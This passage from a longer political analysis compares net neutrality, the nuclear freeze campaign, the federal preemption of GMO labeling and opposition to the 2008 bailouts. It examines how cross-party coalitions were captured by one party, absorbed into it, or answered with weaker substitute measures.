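| House, April 2019: restore the 2015 rules | 231 of 231 | 1 of 191 | 99 |

*Includes two independents who sat with the Democrats.

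Obama's 2014 statement asking for Title II came too late to have caused the split. The gap between the parties was already 66 points when George W. Bush was president, and it was 96 points wide more than three years before the statement. When the Senate voted in November 2011 on whether to cancel the 2010 rules, no Republican voted to keep them.

The gap between the parties widened between 2006 and 2011 mostly because Democratic support rose by 26 points, while Republican support fell by only 4. This looks like partisan capture in which the coalition had few Republicans to lose. It included Gun Owners of America and the Christian Coalition, but never more than a handful of Republicans in Congress. Some of the Democrats' new unity had other causes, though. Many of their more conservative House members lost their seats in 2010, and AT&T had accepted the 2010 rules, so voting for the rules carried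 less risk than voting for Markey's amendment.

Obama may still have influenced the parties before 2014. Republicans knew that the 2010 rules fulfilled an Obama promise, and the White House threatened to veto the House's attempt to cancel them. That could help explain why the last few Republicans stopped supporting net neutrality and why Democrats united behind it. But his influence can't explain the vote of June 2006, when 95 percent of House Republicans opposed net neutrality under a Republican president.

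The second explanation better accounts for that vote and for the measures that some Republicans accepted. Sensenbrenner's bill worked through antitrust law instead of giving the FCC new powers. Martin's order dealt with one company's conduct. The Thune-Upton draft contained most of the rules that Democrats wanted but took away Title II. These Republicans could agree that providers should not block websites, as long as enforcing that principle did not give a regulator wide authority over the industry. After the 2014 court ruling, the FCC needed that wide authority to impose strong rules by itself.

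Obama's statement may still have had an effect that the votes don't show, because Republican support in the House was already at 1 percent and could hardly fall further. The statement may well have made a compromise like Thune and Upton's harder to reach by giving Republicans a reason to treat Title II as Obama's policy and Democrats a reason to accept nothing less.

### Voters did not follow

Two days before the 2017 repeal, large majorities of both parties' voters opposed it. The Program for Public Consultation's *Overwhelming Bipartisan Majority Opposes Repealing Net Neutrality* describes a University of Maryland survey of 1,077 registered voters in which 83 percent opposed the repeal, including 75 percent of Republicans and 89 percent of Democrats. In a new sample of 997 surveyed after the repeal, opposition had risen to 82 percent among Republicans and was 90 percent among Democrats,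 according to the program's *Overwhelming Bipartisan Public Opposition to Repealing Net Neutrality Persists*. The gap between the parties' voters was 8 points, compared with 94 in the Senate.

Respondents read a short briefing and considered arguments from both sides before they answered. Experts for and against net neutrality had reviewed the text. The results therefore show what voters conclude after some thought, whereas an ordinary poll would probably have found many people with no opinion. They suggest that the arguments against the rules did not persuade most Republicans even when presented fairly. The results don't show how much voters cared about the issue. If hardly any Republican voters would choose a candidate based on it, a Republican senator could vote against what most of them want at little risk.

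Republican politicians were also less united against net neutrality outside Washington, DC. In early 2018 Washington State's legislature passed a net neutrality law by 93 to 5 in the House and 35 to 14 in the Senate. State Republicans had heard the same arguments as their colleagues in Congress, but voting for the law did not give national Democratic leaders a victory.

### Federal and state rules in 2026

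President Biden took office in 2021, but the FCC had no Democratic majority until September 2023. The Senate never confirmed Biden's first choice for the open seat, Gigi Sohn, who had helped launch the 2006 coalition when she led the group Public Knowledge. In April 2024 the commission restored the Title II rules, again by a vote of 3 to 2.

Those rules never took effect. A federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, suspended them in August 2024 and struck them down on January 2, 2025, holding that broadband providers offer only an information service under the act. In June 2024, the Supreme Court had ruled that courts should no longer defer to agencies on ambiguous laws, so the judges decided for themselves what the statute meant. Jessica Rosenworcel, the FCC's departing Democratic chair, then asked Congress to put net neutrality into law, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The groups that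 had defended the rules chose not to appeal to the Supreme Court, according to Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025).

The FCC then removed the invalidated rules from its books. The FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete; Safeguarding and Securing the Open Internet* (2025) still requires providers to disclose how they manage traffic, but no longer bans blocking, slowing or paid fast lanes. A future Democratic commission can no longer restore the bans with a 3-2 vote alone. The courts would have to rule differently, or Congress would have to pass a law, which would normally take 60 votes in the Senate.

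State laws have lasted longer. When the FCC repealed its rules in 2017, it also tried to bar states from writing their own, but an appeals court rejected that blanket ban in 2019. The Sixth Circuit's ruling also left state laws in place. Perkins Coie's *Why FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down* notes that laws such as California's and Washington's may influence providers elsewhere, because many providers, especially mobile companies, offer the same service nationwide. The Stanford law professor van Schewick (2026) writes in *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* that AT&T and Verizon stopped exempting their own video apps from customers' data limits when California's law became enforceable.

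The Trump administration is now using federal money to stop states from enforcing net neutrality laws. California is due to receive $1.42 billion to extend broadband to about 270,000 homes and businesses. Van Schewick explains that a clause in the award, Condition 50, would stop the state from enforcing its net neutrality law for 14 years against any provider that takes a share of the money. The clause would cover those providers' services throughout the state, including their mobile networks. The recipients would include Comcast, AT&T and Verizon.

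On November 2, 2026, California's utilities commission accepted its federal broadband grant but wrote to the federal government that it was not giving up its legal duties and would sign contracts with providers only once the disagreements were resolved. The agency that runs the grants replied that the letter did not change the terms, according to The Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026).

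## How the nuclear freeze was taken up by one party and answered with substitutes

The nuclear freeze campaign of 1980 to 1984 was far larger than the campaign for net neutrality, and it too became a Democratic cause. It is a case of absorption, in which a mass movement wins one party's endorsement and loses its independence. Absorption differs from partisan capture, which drives away the other party's members, in that the movement's own organizers lose control. They no longer decide what the movement demands and can't punish politicians who support the demand in name only.

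### A demand that fits on a placard

In 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, urged them to ask both countries to stop together. *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, by the historian Lawrence Wittner, quotes her prediction that most Americans would then agree with the groups.

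Forsberg's "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" came out in April 1980. It called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft meant mainly to carry them. Each side would keep its existing weapons and check that the other had stopped. Deep reductions could follow.

Forsberg explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the freeze movement's goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral." Earlier arms control agreements set separate limits for different kinds of launchers, and few people outside the field could judge whether those limits were fair, but anyone could understand a demand to stop. The sociologist David Meyer observes in *How to Save the World* that movements generally build around demands short enough for a placard. A freeze also suited people with different aims, since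 pacifists could support it as a step toward abolition and people who believed in deterrence could support it as a way to preserve a stable balance.

President Reagan argued that the United States was behind, and that a freeze would lock in its inferior position and leave the Soviets no reason to negotiate reductions. According to The Texas Observer (1982), the campaign's leaders replied that the two arsenals were roughly equal overall, so neither side would gain much by stopping. Critics also worried about cheating. The Federation of American Scientists argued that inspectors could verify much of a freeze, and that a few hidden weapons would add little to arsenals already able to devastate either country.

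### Town meetings, referendums and polls

The first test came in western Massachusetts in November 1980, when 59 of the 62 towns that voted on a freeze approved it. The historian Henry Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, notes that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities that Reagan carried on the same day. Many Reagan voters therefore liked the idea before Reagan had taken office. Once in power, the new administration began a large nuclear buildup, and some of its officials talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. The campaign grew quickly:

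- In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze.
- On June 12, 1982, nearly a million people rallied in New York, the largest political demonstration in the country's history up to then.
- That fall, voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums. About a third of the national electorate had the chance to vote on it.

Californians approved the freeze by 52 to 48 percent while electing Pete Wilson, a Republican who opposed it, to the Senate. Across five national polls in 1983, support averaged 72 percent and opposition 20 percent, almost the same as in 1982.

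These figures measure agreement better than commitment. In a Newsweek poll from March 1982 that Maar cites, 60 percent favored a freeze, but 43 percent had not heard of the campaign for one. Some supporters probably formed their opinion only when the interviewer asked.

### How far the freeze reached the right

The campaign's best-known Republican was Senator Mark Hatfield of Oregon, who had proposed a freeze on deploying strategic weapons in 1979. In March 1982, Hatfield and Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, announced a freeze resolution in the Senate. Hatfield was one of the most liberal Republicans in Congress, so the partnership was bipartisan but did not extend to the conservative wing.

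The Catholic bishops did more to bring in conservatives. In May 1983 they voted 238 to 9 for a pastoral letter calling for a halt to the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. The same letter condemned abortion and asked peace activists who disagreed to reconsider. The bishops joined the left on one demand without giving up their other positions, as members of a single-issue coalition do.

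The White House worried about losing Catholics who had helped elect Reagan. Maar quotes an unsigned memo from December 1982 that proposed countering the bishops with "THE ABORTION ISSUE." Ralph Nader's complaint that opponents use social issues to divide left and right is often hard to document, but this memo is written evidence of the tactic.

Evangelicals were divided. The preacher Billy Graham spoke in favor of the freeze, and a Gallup poll found that evangelicals supported it by more than three to one. Jerry Falwell, who led the conservative group Moral Majority, ran newspaper advertisements against "freezeniks" and said that defeating the freeze mattered more than abortion or school prayer. Reagan gave his "evil empire" speech to an evangelical association in March 1983 partly to turn its members against the freeze.

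Organized conservatives mostly sided with Falwell. The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly offered to help the White House lobby against the freeze, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* called it a "false answer" to a real problem. Wittner's long list of organizations that endorsed the freeze includes churches, unions, nurses and school administrators, but no conservative political group. The freeze was therefore an alliance of the left and center rather than a left-right coalition. Many conservative voters agreed with it, but it had few leaders on the right who could defend it to other conservatives.

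### What Congress voted for

| Date | Chamber | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5, 1982 | House | Replace an immediate freeze with a text Reagan supported | Passed, 204–202 |
| December 7, 1982 | House | Remove money to build the MX missile | Passed, 245–176 |
| May 4, 1983 | House | Call for a freeze, with amendments | Passed, 278–149 |
| May 24, 1983 | House | Release money for the MX | Passed, 239–186 |
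| October 31, 1983 | Senate | Set aside Kennedy's freeze amendment | Passed, 58–40 |
| October 5, 1984 | Senate | Set aside Kennedy's freeze amendment | Passed, 55–42 |

In June 1982 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a resolution for an immediate freeze by 26 votes to 9, with seven Republicans in favor, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*. The White House paid little attention until the final days before the floor vote, when it called or wrote to almost every undecided member, according to the Monitor's *Despite House vote, nuclear freeze may prove potent come November*.

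William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, offered the text that Reagan wanted. It called for a freeze at "equal and substantially reduced levels," according to Voteview, so both countries could keep building until they had agreed on reductions. Broomfield's proposal passed by two votes. Neither version was legally binding, but members who voted for Broomfield's could tell voters that they too had supported a freeze.

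After Democrats gained seats in the November elections, the House voted to remove $988 million for producing the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. It was the first time in memory that either chamber had voted against a nuclear weapon, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public*. This was the closest the freeze's supporters came to stopping something. But Congress had only delayed the missile, as the left-wing journalists Cockburn and Ridgeway pointed out in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (1983).

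The new House took up the freeze in March 1983. Supporters defeated attempts to exempt Reagan's buildup and to make the freeze optional, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*. Opponents then kept the debate going for nearly two months and gradually won changes. The most important was an amendment by Elliott Levitas, a Georgia Democrat, which passed by 221 to 203 and would end a freeze if reductions did not follow within a period set by the negotiators.

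The final text also let the United States modernize and deploy weapons until a treaty took effect, and replace old weapons one for one after that. Both sides claimed victory. Mackay's *The nuclear freeze resolution* quotes a speech in which the House Republican leader, Robert Michel, declared, "The pure 'freeze' has lost." Democrats could reply that the House had still called for a freeze before reductions, which Reagan opposed.

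Less than three weeks later, the House voted to release money for the MX missile, with 239 members in favor. Since 278 had voted for the freeze, at least 82 of the House's 435 members must have voted for both.

That vote is the best evidence that the party had absorbed the campaign. The campaign had helped elect some of these members and had won their endorsement, but it could not stop them from funding the MX, one of the weapons it most opposed. Some of them could defend their votes on the grounds that a mutual freeze would bind the United States only once the Soviets agreed to it, and that the MX might persuade them to agree. If the campaign had kept control of its demand, it could have told voters whether it accepted that argument.

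The House majority for the MX missile shrank from 53 votes in May 1983 to 13 in July, 9 in November and 6 in May 1984. Southern Changes' *Southerners in Congress Save the MX* (1984) reports that 72 House Democrats, 51 of them from the South, supported the missile in that last vote. The missile would have lost if four of these Democrats had changed sides, and their party was about to put the freeze in its platform.

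Republicans held the Senate majority and controlled its agenda. In 1984 Kennedy attached the freeze proposal to a bill raising the limit on government debt, which Congress had to pass, but the Senate set the proposal aside, as it had the year before. The freeze failed the enactment test because the only version to pass either chamber was a nonbinding House resolution.

### Three substitutes for a freeze

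Reagan's staff discussed among themselves how to draw away the movement's supporters. In a memo that Maar found in Reagan's files, an aide named James Cicconi argued that the administration would not succeed in "co-opting any significant part of the freeze movement" unless it adopted "freeze language."

A Senate resolution by Henry Jackson, a Democrat, and John Warner, a Republican, called for a freeze but put no limits on new weapons until the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to cut their forces to equal levels. The White House helped write it, according to Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*. It had 61 sponsors, while Kennedy's version never got more than 42 votes in the Senate.

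Reagan also had actual negotiations to offer. The Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) began in June 1982, and Reagan proposed that each side cut its warheads by a third. That month the Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected the freeze and endorsed Reagan's proposal instead, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate committee kills nuclear-freeze proposal* (1982) reports. The choice was awkward for freeze supporters, because a large cut sounds better than no increase. Most of them also wanted cuts, but they doubted that Reagan would ever get them and wanted to stop the buildup in the meantime.

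Under the "build-down," each country would destroy more than one old warhead for every new one it deployed. If the ratio were two to one, a country with 1,000 warheads that deployed 100 new ones would destroy 200 old ones and end up with 900. A freeze would have left it with 1,000 old warheads and no new ones. The build-down appealed to members of Congress who wanted fewer weapons but also wanted the MX. On the night the Senate first rejected the freeze, it signaled support for the build-down, which Reagan backed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983).

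In March 1983, during the House debate on the freeze, Reagan announced another alternative, the Strategic Defense Initiative. It was a plan to develop a shield against nuclear missiles, and critics called it Star Wars. The physicist Edward Teller had written to Reagan in July 1982 that such technology would be "a uniquely effective reply" to the freeze campaign. Maar argues that the plan let Reagan take momentum from the movement by promising to end the nuclear danger.

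Teller's letter shows what some supporters of missile defense hoped for, but the plan's effect on the freeze is harder to detect. The House passed its freeze resolution six weeks after Reagan's announcement, average support in the 1983 polls was no lower than in 1982, and the freeze got two more Senate votes in 1984 than in 1983. Reagan's proposals seem to have mattered more by giving politicians something else to vote for than by changing public opinion.

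### The Democratic endorsement

Forsberg and a fellow activist had planned from the start to take the freeze into electoral politics by 1984. The Democrats put it in their platform that year, and the campaign's political arm, Freeze Voter '84, worked to defeat Reagan. Some activists had supported Jesse Jackson for the Democratic nomination, but the more cautious Walter Mondale won it. He did not make arms control a defining issue of the election, and he lost 49 states to Reagan.

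The endorsement gave the campaign little it could use. Once the campaign was working to remove a Republican president, it had less to offer Republicans who might have voted for a freeze, and it could hardly threaten to oppose Mondale. Republican support in Congress was already slipping. Four Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted for the 1983 resolution, compared with seven the year before, according to Time's *Old resolutions never die, they just get amended*.

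The 1984 defeat was probably not the only cause of the movement's decline. News coverage had begun to fall after 1983. In September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, which made an agreement with its leaders harder to defend. In 1987 the campaign merged with an older disarmament group, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy. The freeze movement faded while Reagan, who opposed it, was still president, whereas the later antiwar movement lost its Democratic supporters when their party won.

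### Did the movement change Reagan's policy?

Meyer (1993) attributes the freeze movement's decline in *Institutionalizing Dissent* to the way American government spreads power among many institutions. Protesters can easily find ways to take part, but much of this participation is ritual, and it divides and co-opts their movement. Freeze supporters, for example, could win a town meeting, a state referendum and a House resolution without gaining control over any missiles. In *How to Save the World*, Meyer adds that protest declines once institutions appear able to manage a problem, even if they have not solved it.

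The second part of this explanation fits 1984 less well. Soviet negotiators had walked out of the arms talks at the end of 1983, so there were no negotiations to reassure anyone. Reagan's more conciliatory speeches may have reassured people instead, or activists may have put their hopes in the election.

Wittner thinks the movement largely succeeded. In April 1982, soon after Kennedy and Hatfield announced their resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." In the fall of 1983, Reagan told Secretary of State George Shultz that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose abolishing nuclear weapons. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later said that the White House had seen the freeze as a threat to its weapons program and possibly to Reagan's reelection. Wittner argues that this pressure,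 together with Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985, led Reagan and George H. W. Bush to the treaties that followed.

The evidence that pressure changed Reagan's language is strong, but the evidence that it led to the treaties is weaker. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles grew out of a proposal Reagan made in November 1981, when many Americans had not yet heard of the freeze campaign. European protest more likely influenced that proposal. In a passage quoted by the History News Network, Reagan recalled that public feeling in West Germany and elsewhere in Europe was one reason for opening talks.

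Other historians, whom Maar disputes, give more weight to Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons. Gorbachev also changed what the Soviets would accept after he came to power, when the American movement was already shrinking. Wittner replies that Gorbachev had taken ideas from Western disarmament campaigners, so the movement may have influenced the treaties through Moscow as well as Washington.

Meyer's view of the movement's influence is closer to Wittner's than the word "co-optation" suggests. Meyer credits the movement with pushing Reagan to renounce talk of winnable nuclear war and to restore arms control, which gave Gorbachev room to pursue reforms. But the treaties of 1987 and 1991 reduced existing arsenals, as Reagan had wanted in 1982, rather than starting with the general halt to building new weapons that Forsberg had proposed. If the freeze movement helped bring the treaties about,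 its main achievement was to help turn Reagan's substitute for the freeze into actual reductions.

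## How a weaker federal law replaced state GMO labeling

Campaigners wanted a label on any food made from genetically modified organisms (GMOs), in this case crops whose genes scientists had altered in a laboratory. Vermont began requiring such labels on July 1, 2016. Twenty-eight days later, President Obama signed a federal law that overrode Vermont's and promised a weaker national label. Congress had answered the nuclear freeze campaign with resolutions and rival proposals instead of a law, which left its supporters free to keep asking for a freeze.

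Federal preemption can set a floor or a ceiling for state laws. The federal minimum wage is a floor, because states may require employers to pay more. Under a ceiling, states may not go beyond the federal rule. A weak floor does a coalition little harm, since it keeps its stronger state laws and can campaign for others. A weak ceiling, which some members of Congress also want to impose on state AI laws, overrides the coalition's stronger state laws and stops it from winning more, even if nobody in the coalition has changed their mind.

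### Worry that did not follow party lines

Most American corn and soybeans are genetically modified, and food companies turn them into corn syrup, starch and oil. *Poll finds most Americans want GMO food labels* (Jalonick, 2015) describes a national survey in which 66 percent of adults favored mandatory labels and 7 percent opposed them. Support was 71 percent among Democrats, 64 percent among Republicans and more than 60 percent among conservative Republicans.

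Views on safety differed just as little by party. In Pew Research Center's *Public Opinion About Food* (2015), 57 percent of adults called genetically modified food unsafe to eat, with no significant difference by party or ideology. A later Pew survey, *The New Food Fights*, also let people answer that such food was no different from other food, and only 39 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats called it worse for health. In each party, 16 percent cared a great deal about the issue, so support for labels was broad but mostly not intense.

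A committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine examined almost 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that engineered crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Its report, *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), concludes that protecting public health does not justify mandatory labels, but adds that the decision also involves value choices that science cannot settle. The board of the American Association for the Advancement of Science had gone further in 2012, warning that labels would mislead and alarm consumers.

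The campaigners' strongest argument was therefore that shoppers had a right to know whether their food contained GMOs. This argument suited a broad coalition because people could want the information out of fear for their health, dislike of pesticides or distrust of large seed companies such as Monsanto.

### Three narrow defeats, then Vermont

California voted on GMO labeling first, with Proposition 37 in November 2012. The measure was well ahead five weeks before the election but fell steadily in the polls during heavy television advertising, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California’s Prop. 37 food labeling initiative trailing badly*. Opponents including Monsanto, PepsiCo and Coca-Cola spent more than $46 million, CBS News' *Voters Defeat Prop. 37 Aimed At Labeling GM Foods* reports, while supporters raised $9.2 million, according to AgroPages' *California rejects proposal to label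 GMO foods* (2012). The measure lost by 51.4 to 48.6 percent.

Washington State's Initiative 522 lost by 51.1 to 48.9 percent a year later, after opponents spent about $22 million and supporters roughly $8 million. In 2014 Oregon's Measure 92 lost by 837 votes out of 1.5 million.

In June, SurveyUSA's Oregon poll found 51 percent in favor of labeling, 14 percent opposed and 35 percent undecided. By late October the figures were 44, 43 and 13. Opposition had risen by 29 points while support had fallen by only 7, so the advertisements, if they were the cause, probably worked mainly on undecided voters. Many of the supporters counted in national polls had not yet heard the case against labels.

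State legislatures were easier to win. In Maine, a Republican, Lance Harvell, sponsored a labeling law, and the Republican governor, Paul LePage, signed it. But Maine's law and a similar one in Connecticut would take effect only if neighboring states passed similar laws. Vermont passed a law without that condition, by 114 to 30 in the House and 28 to 2 in the Senate, and the governor signed it in May 2014.

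### Why a small state moved national companies

Under Vermont's GMO labeling law, a food company could print separate packages for the state, stop selling there, or put the label on its packages everywhere. Separate packages meant keeping two versions of every product apart in factories, warehouses and the trucks of distributors that served several states. The cost of doing this depended on how many products a company sold and hardly at all on the state's population, which is about 625,000. A mistake could cost up to $1,000 a day for each product.

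A trade association for food manufacturers sued, but in April 2015 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. Campbell Soup announced in January 2016 that it would label its products nationwide. General Mills did the same in March, saying that labeling for only one state would drive up prices for all its customers. Mars, Kellogg and ConAgra soon followed.

Companies also had to plan for future laws in other states, which might require different wording or exempt different foods. *Senate Report 114-403* presents federal preemption as the solution to this "state-by-state patchwork."

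### How Congress came to require a label

The industry preferred a federal law that would keep labels voluntary and override state labeling requirements. Mike Pompeo, a Kansas Republican, sponsored such a bill, and the House passed it in July 2015 by 275 to 150, with 45 Democrats in favor and 12 Republicans against. In March 2016 a similar measure got only 48 of the 60 votes it needed to advance in the Senate. Its opponents had formed a blocking coalition that was unusually strong because Vermont's labeling law would take effect if Congress did nothing.

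With the July deadline close, the industry accepted a mandatory label in exchange for preemption. Pat Roberts of Kansas and Debbie Stabenow of Michigan, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Agriculture Committee, negotiated the text. The Senate passed it 63 to 30 and the House 306 to 117. Republicans held 54 Senate seats and 247 House seats, so at least 9 senators and 59 representatives from the Democratic side must have voted yes. Bernie Sanders and Patrick Leahy of Vermont and Jeff Merkley of Oregon led the opposition. Nader distinguishes this kind of centrist deal from a left-right coalition.

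The U.S. Congress's *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2016) bars states from requiring any label on genetically engineered food that differs from the federal one. It also bars them from requiring such labels on restaurant food and seeds, even though the federal requirement covers neither.

National Law Review's *Forget About Vermont!* points out that the federal law preempted state labeling laws at once, while the federal label had to wait for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) to write a rule. The department finished the rule in December 2018, but it did not become fully mandatory until January 2022, so no government in the country could enforce a GMO label for more than five years.

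The law also let manufacturers choose whether to disclose with a sentence, a symbol or a code that shoppers scan with a phone. The words beside the code had to read "Scan here for more food information," which did not mention genetic engineering. Inspectors could audit a company's records and publish the results, but the law set no fines and ruled out recalls.

Congress defined "bioengineered" food as food that "contains genetic material" altered by certain laboratory techniques. Before the vote, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that this definition might exclude oil from engineered soybeans, because refining removes the genetic material. USDA's lawyer told Stabenow that the department would have the authority to include such foods. Senators could therefore vote for the same definition while expecting different labels. This is Sunstein's reverse case, in which people agree on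 general words that an agency must later make specific.

The department chose the narrower meaning. Its 2018 rule exempted food in which standard tests could not detect modified genetic material. It also required the word "bioengineered" in every disclosure, although shoppers were more familiar with "GMO."

### One can of soda under two laws

A 12-ounce can of cola sweetened with syrup from engineered corn contains about 39 grams of sugars. The drink weighs about 370 grams, so the sweetener makes up around 10.5 percent of it.

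| | Vermont's law | Federal rule of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What matters | How the ingredient was produced | What tests can detect in it |
| Threshold | Engineered ingredients above 0.9 percent of total weight | Any detectable modified genetic material from an engineered ingredient |
| The corn syrup | 10.5 percent, so the law applies | Undetectable after refining, so the drink is exempt |
| On the can | "Partially produced with genetic engineering" | Nothing |

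To qualify for the federal exemption, the maker must keep records showing that a validated refining process makes the genetic material undetectable, but it need not test each batch. The exemption does not by itself let the maker call the drink "non-GMO." The law does allow that claim for certified organic food, which benefits the organic producers who had backed the state campaigns.

A can of engineered sweet corn, by contrast, would need a disclosure under both laws, because it still contains the crop's genetic material. But many engineered crops reach shoppers as oil, sugar or syrup. The Center for Food Safety, which campaigns for labeling, estimates that the rule exempted about 70 percent of GMO ingredients, according to Food Dive's *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling* (2026).

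### The courts reopen the exemption

The center, several retailers and other groups sued USDA in 2020. On October 31, 2025, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled mostly in their favor. Collins (2025) wrote for the court in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* that a food can contain something a particular test fails to detect. Tests differ in sensitivity, and USDA had never defined how sensitive a test must be. Its rule allowed a company to keep using an old refining process after better tests began to detect genetic material in the product.

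The court also ordered an end to the use of the scannable code or a text message to meet the requirement. The department's study had found that the code did not give shoppers enough access to the information. But the judges upheld the word "bioengineered" and rejected the argument that every refined food must carry a label. Congress had told the department to decide what amount of engineered material makes a food bioengineered, so it may still exempt small amounts if it justifies the exemption on that basis.

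That may let the exemption return. In a 2026 brief, the government called its mistake minor and argued that the department "could adopt the same rule on remand," according to Wiley Rein's *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape* (2026). On August 3, 2026, a judge required new rules before 2028 and refused the department's request to wait until 2029 for part of them. The new rules may require a label on the can of cola, or the department may set a threshold that leaves it unlabeled.

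### What "Make America Healthy Again" has done

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary since February 2025, leads Make America Healthy Again (MAHA), a movement that brought worries about industrial food into a Republican administration. KFF found that about 41 percent of adults support the movement. Two-thirds of these supporters are Republicans or lean Republican, and 21 percent are Democrats or lean Democratic.

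Food Dive called the August ruling a significant win for MAHA, but the lawsuit behind it began years before the movement did, and the administration's lawyers opposed the suit. The Agriculture Department is responsible for GMO labels, and Kennedy runs a different department, which has concentrated on other things. In August 2026 the FDA proposed making companies disclose more about chemicals that they themselves have declared safe (Zimmerman, 2026, *FDA lays out plan to close ingredients ‘loophole’ targeted by RFK Jr*). In December the administration released the first federal definition of ultraprocessed food (Zimmerman, 2026, *Trump admin releases first federal definition of ultraprocessed foods*).

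MAHA's closest link to the old campaign is its opposition to pesticides. Most engineered crops can survive the weedkiller glyphosate, so farmers can spray it over a whole field. MAHA's supporters lean heavily Republican, but banning glyphosate still has similar support in both parties. In an April 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 70 percent of Republicans and 69 percent of Democrats favored a ban.

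The movement has had more effect on state labeling. In June 2025 Texas passed a law requiring warnings on foods that contain any of 44 additives. That fall, large food companies formed a group to lobby for a federal standard that would override state ingredient laws, much as they had after Vermont passed its GMO labeling law.

### A national label won, or a stronger one lost

Supporters of the 2016 deal can point out that labeling had lost all three of these statewide votes, and that the only state law in force covered one American in 500. The federal label applies everywhere, including states whose legislatures would not have passed one. It passes both the enactment and survival tests, since it has lasted through three changes of party in the White House and much longer than net neutrality's federal rules did.

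But a substitute can pass both tests without giving the coalition what it asked for. In the summer of 2016, large companies were already printing Vermont's wording on packages across the country, and the federal law allowed them to stop. It also removed the threat of more state laws like Vermont's, which had been the campaigners' main source of pressure on the industry. The campaigners were left to argue with one agency about definitions, and ten years later they are still trying to get corn syrup covered.

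The case for the deal is stronger if Vermont's law was about to fall anyway. Congress probably wasn't the main threat, since the voluntary labeling bill had been 12 votes short in the Senate. Republicans lost two seats there that November, so a blocking coalition could have held even under President Trump. The outcome in court was harder to predict, because food manufacturers had appealed on the grounds that Vermont was forcing them to speak against their will, and the federal law ended the case before the appeals court ruled.

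## Why opponents of the 2008 bailouts agreed on the enemy but not the remedy

Unlike the GMO campaigners, who all wanted the same label, the Americans who opposed the 2008 bank bailouts did not agree on a remedy. People on the left and right agreed that the government was rescuing the firms that had caused the financial crisis. But much of the left wanted to regulate the big banks more strictly or break them up, while much of the right wanted the government to stop protecting them and otherwise leave them alone. The two sides did work together on one concrete demand, an audit of the US central bank (the Federal Reserve).

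### A blocking coalition that lasted four days

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the George W. Bush administration asked Congress for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets that banks could no longer sell. The House rejected the plan on September 29 by 228 votes to 205, despite what MPR News' *House rejects bailout plan* (2008) calls "urgent pleas" from Bush and the leaders of both parties. Democrats voted 140 to 95 in favor, and Republicans voted 133 to 65 against.

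Many Republican opponents objected to the government taking over private losses, and some had proposed an insurance program that the banks would pay for. Liberal opponents complained that the bill did too little for people who were losing their homes, and many wanted to let bankruptcy judges reduce mortgage debts. The two groups could still vote no together, because blocking a bill doesn't require agreement on an alternative.

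Some of the no votes had little to do with ideology. The election was five weeks away and the rescue was unpopular. The statistician Nate Silver counted 38 members in close races, and 30 of them voted no. The other members split almost evenly, with 197 in favor and 198 against.

The Dow Jones stock index fell nearly 7 percent that day. The Senate then passed the bill after adding tax breaks and higher limits on deposit insurance, and the House approved it 263 to 171 on October 3. Support had grown by 32 votes among Democrats and 26 among Republicans, though most Republicans still voted no, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 681*. The opponents had no common alternative to offer colleagues who now feared that doing nothing would be worse.

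### Ron Paul and Alan Grayson's audit

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, was also lending huge sums to banks without a vote in Congress, and it refused to name the borrowers. Supporters of the campaign to "audit the Fed" wanted its decisions reviewed by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Outside accountants already checked the Fed's books every year, but a 1978 law barred the GAO from reviewing its decisions on interest rates and its dealings with foreign central banks.

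Ron Paul, a libertarian Republican from Texas, and Alan Grayson, a liberal Democrat from Florida, proposed in 2009 to lift most of those restrictions. Paul wanted to abolish the Fed, while Grayson wanted to find out where the money had gone. The proposal had organized support on the left, including from Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition of nearly 200 consumer, labor and civil rights groups (*AFR Supports Auditing the Federal Reserve*, 2009). In November the House Financial Services Committee adopted it by 43 votes to 26. According to The Nation's *House Rebels Force Fed Audit, Real Economy Onto Agenda*, 28 Republicans and 15 Democrats voted yes, while the chairman, Barney Frank, and 25 other Democrats voted no.

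The alliance in the House ran from the center to the far right, although it looked like the two ends of Congress defeating the middle. Roughly 150 House Democrats had co-sponsored Paul's original bill. Brookings' *The Movement to Audit the Federal Reserve* found that Blue Dogs, a group of moderate and conservative Democrats, were more likely than liberals to have signed, and that members from the districts Obama had won most heavily were less likely. Left and right were allied mainly among the organizations outside Congress that campaigned for the audit.

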